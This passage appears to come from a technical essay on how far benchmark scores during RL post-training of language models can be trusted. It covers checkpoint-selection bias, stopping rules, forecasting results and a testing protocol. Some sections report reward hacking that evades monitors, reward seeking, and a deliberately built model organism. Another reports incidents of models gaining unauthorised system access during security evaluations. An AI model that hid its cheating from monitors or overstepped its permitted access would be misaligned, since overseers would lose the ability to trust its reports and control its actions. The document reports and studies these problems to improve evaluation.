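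A replication with open models and data had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model's trait scores improved in fields left out of training, as did its scores on other alignment tests. The same approach gave much weaker results on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

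Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. Either reason would make the gains depend on the starting model as well as the reward. The successful replication used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, so it doesn't show that the effect is equally strong in other companies' models.

### Opposite movements inside an average

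Averages can hide large changes even on tasks in the training mixture. AIML-TUDA, a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, produced *Olmo-3.1-7B-Think* by training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model for a further 1,850 RL steps. It kept the original recipe and data, and the extra training amounted to about one more pass over the problems.

| Category | Change (points) | Before | After |
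|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −10.5 | 52.1 | 41.6 |
| Coding | −1.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Maths | −0.6 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Knowledge | −0.5 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| Logic | 0.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| SLR-Bench (logical reasoning) | +0.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Reasoning | +0.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Safety | +3.8 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Instruction following | +6.6 | 64.9 | 71.5 |

The extra training made the model better at following exact instructions and much worse at open-ended conversation, but the average of the nine categories only went from 59.4 to 59.3. Someone who followed only the average would have missed both changes. AIML-TUDA describes the loss in chat as a known drawback of long RLVR training. The chat data in the mixture had prevented such a loss for Ettinger and colleagues, but it didn't prevent one over a second pass.

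This is a single run, so the small changes in maths, knowledge and coding could be due to chance. The changes in instruction following and chat are much larger than the usual variation of about a point between repeated runs. They also match the earlier opposite movements on IFEval and AlpacaEval, which makes instruction following and chat one of the better-supported examples of a trade-off.

The way benchmarks are weighted can determine whether their average rises or falls. Suppose a score drops by 5 points on a test with 1,000 questions and rises by 20 on one with 100. The average rises by 7.5 points if both tests count equally, but falls by 2.7 if every question counts equally. Hu and colleagues weight benchmarks by the number of answers, so large tests dominate their averages. In their controlled run on maths, the loss of 1.8 points in "other subjects" combined a gain in code with a loss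 on knowledge-heavy tests.

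## What evaluations during training can and cannot be relied on to show

Developers use the benchmark scores available during training to notice breakdowns, choose a checkpoint, decide when to stop, predict how the final model will perform and judge whether it is safe to release. Irregular gains on unseen tasks matter little for noticing breakdowns, but they make predictions and safety judgements much less reliable.

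### Noticing a broken run

Breakdowns are usually large enough to show up on a small test. Jin and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, lost 68 points on a safety test. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each has a standard error of at most 5 points, so running such a test often would catch a fall of that size.

False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose a team runs 20 benchmarks at each of 50 checkpoints, which gives 1,000 scores. Even if the model never changes, about 23 of those scores will be more than two standard errors below the model's true score, and about one will be more than three below. If the team reacts only when a benchmark is more than two standard errors low at two consecutive checkpoints, it can expect about one false alarm in every two runs.

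A real drop on one unseen benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the run is broken. The model may have changed its answer format, or training may have weakened one ability while improving another. Reading a few dozen outputs is often the quickest way to find the cause.

Scores are worst at revealing reward hacking, because hacking raises the reward. Developers can use a monitor, such as another language model, to detect cheating and penalise it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss most cheating later, and a falling count of detected cheats could mean either less cheating or better-disguised cheating. A second monitor that doesn't affect the reward would give a more trustworthy count.

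### Choosing a checkpoint

Teams often test many checkpoints and report the one with the highest score. This makes the result look better than it is, even if they measured every score honestly.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring checkpoint will therefore score about 60 + 1.87 × 2 = 63.7%, which is 3.7 points above its true score by chance alone. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints and the size of the error.

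| Checkpoints compared | Bias with an error of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 11.2 |

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is still worthwhile when the checkpoints really differ. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 will score about 5.3 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead will reflect a true difference.

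To remove the bias, the team can score the chosen checkpoint again on questions that weren't used to choose it, because its luck on the old questions won't carry over. In the example with equally good checkpoints, the second score will be 60% on average, still with an error of 2 points. Asking the old questions again would remove only the luck in sampling answers, not the luck in which questions were included.

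The second set gives an unbiased score only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. If the team compares five equally good training recipes on it and reports the highest score, that score will again be biased upward, by 2.3 points.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception, guided by scores on safety benchmarks. They then tested the best methods separately, on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. The improvements carried over to all three.

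When gains are irregular, the benchmark used to choose a checkpoint matters as much as the bias. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.1 across checkpoints. A checkpoint two standard deviations above the mean on one will, on average, be only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on the other, so for the second benchmark the choice is almost random. Choosing by the average score across benchmarks can also favour a checkpoint that has lost an important ability. A team can avoid this by setting a minimum score on each test that matters and choosing only among checkpoints that meet every minimum.

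### Deciding when to stop

The training reward is a poor guide to when scores on unseen tasks will stop improving, because those scores can level off before or after the reward does. But the unseen scores are too noisy for a simple rule such as stopping at the first fall. Suppose the true score rises by half a point per checkpoint and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Each measured score will be lower than the previous one 43% of the time, so a team using this rule will usually stop within a few checkpoints. Comparing the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before gives an expected difference of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is just about detectable.

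A flat curve can't rule out a late discovery like the one in Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. Sampling more answers can help, because successes may become more common long before they affect an ordinary score. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 95% if the success rate is 0.1%, but only 26% if it is 0.01%. If later checkpoints succeed more often than earlier ones, the run is probably worth continuing.

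Stopping too late wastes compute, but a team that has saved its checkpoints can go back to an earlier one. This matters because scores can peak early, as they did in SFT for Jin and colleagues' card-game models when tested under new rules. Stopping too early loses any gains that were still to come.

Sometimes no checkpoint is best at everything. Training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for longer made it better at following instructions but worse at chat. Statistics can't determine whether that is a good trade, so the team has to decide which losses it would accept, preferably before it sees the scores.

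### Forecasting the result of RL

ScaleRL's curves can forecast scores on new problems of the kind used in training once a run is well under way. Before paying for RL, developers also want to know which SFT model to start from, and many pick the one with the highest benchmark score.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether models that score higher after SFT also score higher after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO on maths problems, and found that this often did not hold. Repeating the same SFT data eight times gave a higher score before RL than repeating it twice, but a clearly lower score afterwards. Training on the shortest worked solutions also raised scores quickly during SFT but led to worse results after RL. For one Qwen model, more SFT substantially raised the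 score before RL but lowered the score after it.

Researchers found two measures that predict the results of RL better than benchmark scores after SFT do. One is the loss on held-out reasoning, which measures how badly the model predicts worked solutions it did not train on. When SFT repeats the same data too often, benchmark scores can keep rising while this loss gets worse, a sign of overfitting. The other is pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, and so includes rare successes that RL can build on.

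The table shows how well each measure, taken before RL, predicted the models' ranking by score after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted and actual rankings were identical.

| What differed in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
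| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

The loss can't be used to compare different sets of examples, because each set has its own held-out solutions, and some are easier to predict than others. Pass@64 avoids this problem but takes many more samples; Kang and colleagues averaged it over 256 answers per question.

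The predicted score is also the best from at least four RL runs and several checkpoints of each, so it is higher than a typical run would reach. This probably affects the models' ranking less than their scores, since every model had a similar number of chances. More importantly for unseen tasks, the RL and all seven benchmarks were in maths, so the results don't show that pass@64 in maths predicts gains in law or conversation.

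The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast the reward rises during RL:

dR/dt = κη × σ_R

Here R is the average reward, t is the number of training batches, κη is one constant for the whole recipe, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers to the same question.

Two hypothetical models with the same average reward of 50% show why the spread matters. The first solves every question half the time, so its groups contain both right and wrong answers and σ_R is 0.5. The second always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so σ_R is zero and the formula predicts no further progress. Pass@k would also distinguish them, since at large k it would be close to 100% for the first model and 50% for the second.

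Beam fitted the constant on a single run and then predicted the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, explaining about 62% of the variation, which is better than predictions from pass@k alone. But they only cover gains in what the reward measures, which by definition excludes unseen benchmarks.

Weights may be easier to forecast during training than benchmark scores. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one dominant direction of change in each weight matrix accounts for over 99% of the gains in reasoning, and that the weights move along it almost linearly. In its tests on eight models, extrapolating the final weights from early checkpoints made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

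A team could run any unseen benchmark on such an extrapolated model before the real run ends. It is unclear whether the extrapolation also reproduces losses and gains outside reasoning, but testing this with checkpoints from finished runs would take little compute. Benchmark scores can still rise suddenly even when the weights shift steadily along a linear path.

If RL mostly changes how often a model uses each method, a team could also forecast a score from those frequencies. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* supports this, finding that each reasoning pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable during RL while the mix of patterns changed. But such forecasts may not always be reliable, because Pang and Wang's mixed training also seems to have made the model better at carrying out the same method.

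### What a high score on new questions shows

Even a precise, unbiased score may say little about performance elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, show this by comparing two models on the same test. They train one on the benchmark's training questions and the other, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. The Oracle Performance Gap is

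gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score.

A large gap means seeing the test questions in advance helped a lot. For Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the gap after RL was close to zero.

| Benchmark | Model | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.00% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
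| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.07% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (maths) | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.77% |
| DeepScaler (maths) | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.49% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The HeadQA result is the most convincing, because RL raised scores by 12 to 23 points and the ordinary models got at least 97% of the oracle's gain. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter oracle gained only 2.4 points, so there was little room for a gap between it and the ordinary model. The gap also stayed below 2% with Llama-3-8B, with another RL algorithm, and on tests of logic and multi-step questions.

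After SFT, the gaps ranged from 4.66% to 36.04%. But SFT also damaged most of these models, which makes the contrast less clear. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on MATH before training and 40.0% after SFT on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer learn much about generalisation by splitting a benchmark into training and test questions. A more favourable interpretation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries too little information for the model to memorise individual answers, so it has to learn something that works across the whole benchmark. Under either interpretation, the test score measures performance on one kind of question, and researchers need other tests to find out how far the improvement extends.

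The first of three tests used maths problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, with a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained on each level. The models' average scores were nearly identical, from 78.6% to 80.1%, so the averages alone would not have shown that scores on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%.

But each model had trained on one of the five sets used in this comparison, and the model that scored 64% had trained on the same problems it was tested on. On new problems of the same level, a model trained on the hardest level scored 52.5%, up from 50.0% before training. The 64% model's lead therefore probably came largely from familiarity with the problems, which also suggests that RL can cause some memorisation when problems are hard.

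For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the hardest level raised the average on fresh problems from 69.0% to 78.5%, while training on the easiest raised it only to 72.0%. This supports including difficult problems in training. However, Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their scores on these same problems, so all the reported gains are somewhat too high.

The second test measured how gains changed with distance from the training data. Models were trained on 2,000 maths problems with similar content, then tested on five groups of problems that were progressively less similar to these, as judged by a program that compares texts by meaning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.25 on the nearest and lost 3.75 on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 3.75 points amounts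 to three problems and could be chance, but the steady decline across the groups in both models is more convincing.

In the third test, the model had to follow a false rule given in each problem. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, and the model had to find the value of (3x − 2) / (x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule the answer is 3, but the model used the usual order and answered 1. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. These drops show a weakness, but without scores for the untrained models on the altered problems, we can't tell whether RL caused it.

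A total score also doesn't show which part of a task improved. RL can raise the scores of agents that answer questions by searching the web by up to 32 points. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) traced the sources of this gain by splitting each attempt between the trained and untrained versions of an agent. It assigned each of four roles (reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and extracting the answer) to one version or the other, in all 16 combinations. Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for more of it in larger models and in models that already gave well-formed answers. A higher total score is therefore not a good reason to expect better searching on another task.

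### Which learned behaviour a test brings out

A model can do well on every test that resembles its training and still behave differently elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at ICLR 2026, demonstrates an extreme case. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a problem to study that problem.

The researchers first used SFT to teach one model a mixture of policies, or ways of behaving. RL then strengthened whichever policies earned the most reward on the training questions. In one experiment, they gave the model the same questions with two different formatting tags. RL on questions with either tag reduced performance on questions with the other to zero.

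A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose one policy answers correctly only when tag A is present, another only when tag B is present, and the model follows each half the time. It scores 50% with either tag. RL with tag A rewards only the first policy, so the model learns to follow it always. Its score rises to 100% with tag A and falls to 0% with tag B, even though neither policy has changed and the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

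A real model might distinguish training tasks from others in subtler ways. For example, the training set may cover only some kinds of task, or tasks after release may contain signs of a later date, such as a mention of a software version that did not exist during training. Adding the failed tasks to the training set may then improve scores on those tasks without changing behaviour on the next new kind of task.

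The setup is deliberately simple, and the failure it produces may not resemble natural ones. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens. It is still a reason to test the same questions in different formats and with different dates, because a score that depends heavily on such details is a poor guide to behaviour after release.

Another approach is to measure what training selects for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause. A trait is any measurable tendency of a model, including undesirable ones such as deception. The researchers report that they verified the framework across several RL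 pipelines.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, took up a similar question separately and arrived at an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be scored from the model's answers alone, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the trait's score in an answer, ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance. An extra term is needed for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents them.

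Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. Then 40% of all answers agree with the hint. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share that agrees becomes 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. Agreement rises by 4 points, although the reward does not depend on it, because it was more common among correct answers. If no answers had agreed with the hint, this update could not have increased agreement.

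Soubki and colleagues tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. Their estimates closely followed the measured changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model.

The equation follows from the definitions, so this agreement mainly shows that the covariance can be estimated well from samples. The calculation also needs the checkpoint after the update, so it can explain a change only once it has happened. The covariance may be harder to estimate for long answers. If each token's log-probability shifts by a random 0.01, the total shift is typically about 0.1 for 100 tokens and 1 for 10,000, and with the larger shift a few answers dominate the estimate. Still, the calculation could show a team which traits are rising with the reward early enough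 to change the training data.

### Judging safety before release

Unrepresentative results can do the most harm in safety testing. Beam's researchers found that RL can dramatically change how common safety-relevant behaviours are, so tests run before RL may not represent the final model. They still consider the SFT checkpoint informative, and industry reports have found that most of these behaviours are already present in the SFT model.

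A pattern found during one model's RL may not appear in another's. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward seeking, meaning a tendency to please the grader instead of doing the intended task. They used invented documents to teach checkpoints of a model what its grader favored and what, for example, users wanted or the law required, then tracked how the model's preferences shifted during RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the same shift.

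Evaluations can easily miss rare behaviour. Even if 1,000 attempts are all harmless, the true rate of harmful behaviour could still be 0.3%, which would mean thousands of incidents in a few million uses. This limit applies even if the test perfectly represents real use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's evaluations do include models that are not yet final. These tests carry their own risks because the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions.

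Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million, including records from RL training, and found no others as serious. If incidents occurred in three of every 141,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts would have a 2% chance of catching one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. So earlier evaluations had detected the tendencies, but this did not prevent the incidents.

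*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted some RL after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. A pause gives a developer time to fix a known problem, but the model still needs new tests when training resumes, because a safety result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested.

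### A protocol for testing during training

A team can get more reliable information from the same budget by planning its tests before the run. The example below is for a model trained on maths.

| Distance from training | Example of a test | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 1,000 maths problems kept out of training | Every 100 steps |
| Changed rules or format | The same problems with altered rules or answer formats | Every few hundred steps |
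| New subject | Logic, coding and science | Every few hundred steps |
| New kind of behaviour | Chat, exact instructions and safety | Every few hundred steps, and in full on the final model |

1. **Measure the starting model first.** Run every test on it with the same software, prompts and sampling settings that the later checkpoints will use. Include pass@k at a large k, and save the outputs.
2. **Write down the rules for decisions.** State which scores will decide the choice of checkpoint, how large a loss is acceptable on each test and what would stop the run.
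3. **Keep separate questions for choosing and reporting.** Use one set to pick checkpoints, data and settings. Open the other only when those choices are final. Where possible, the reporting set should include whole benchmarks that the team has not used before.
4. **Repeat the run with different seeds.** Three full runs are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a recipe. If the team can afford only one, it can repeat a shorter or smaller version to get a rough idea of the variation, and say that it did so.
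5. **Report each test separately, with error bars.** State whether they cover the sampling of answers, the choice of questions, the training seed or all three.
6. **Investigate surprises before explaining them.** Rescore the saved outputs with a second answer extractor, read some of them, and repeat the test with new questions. Test neighbouring checkpoints too if a score seems to have jumped.
7. **Retest the model that will be released.** Run the full safety tests on the final weights, in several formats and realistic settings. Repeat them after any further training, even if the extra training targets something unrelated to safety.
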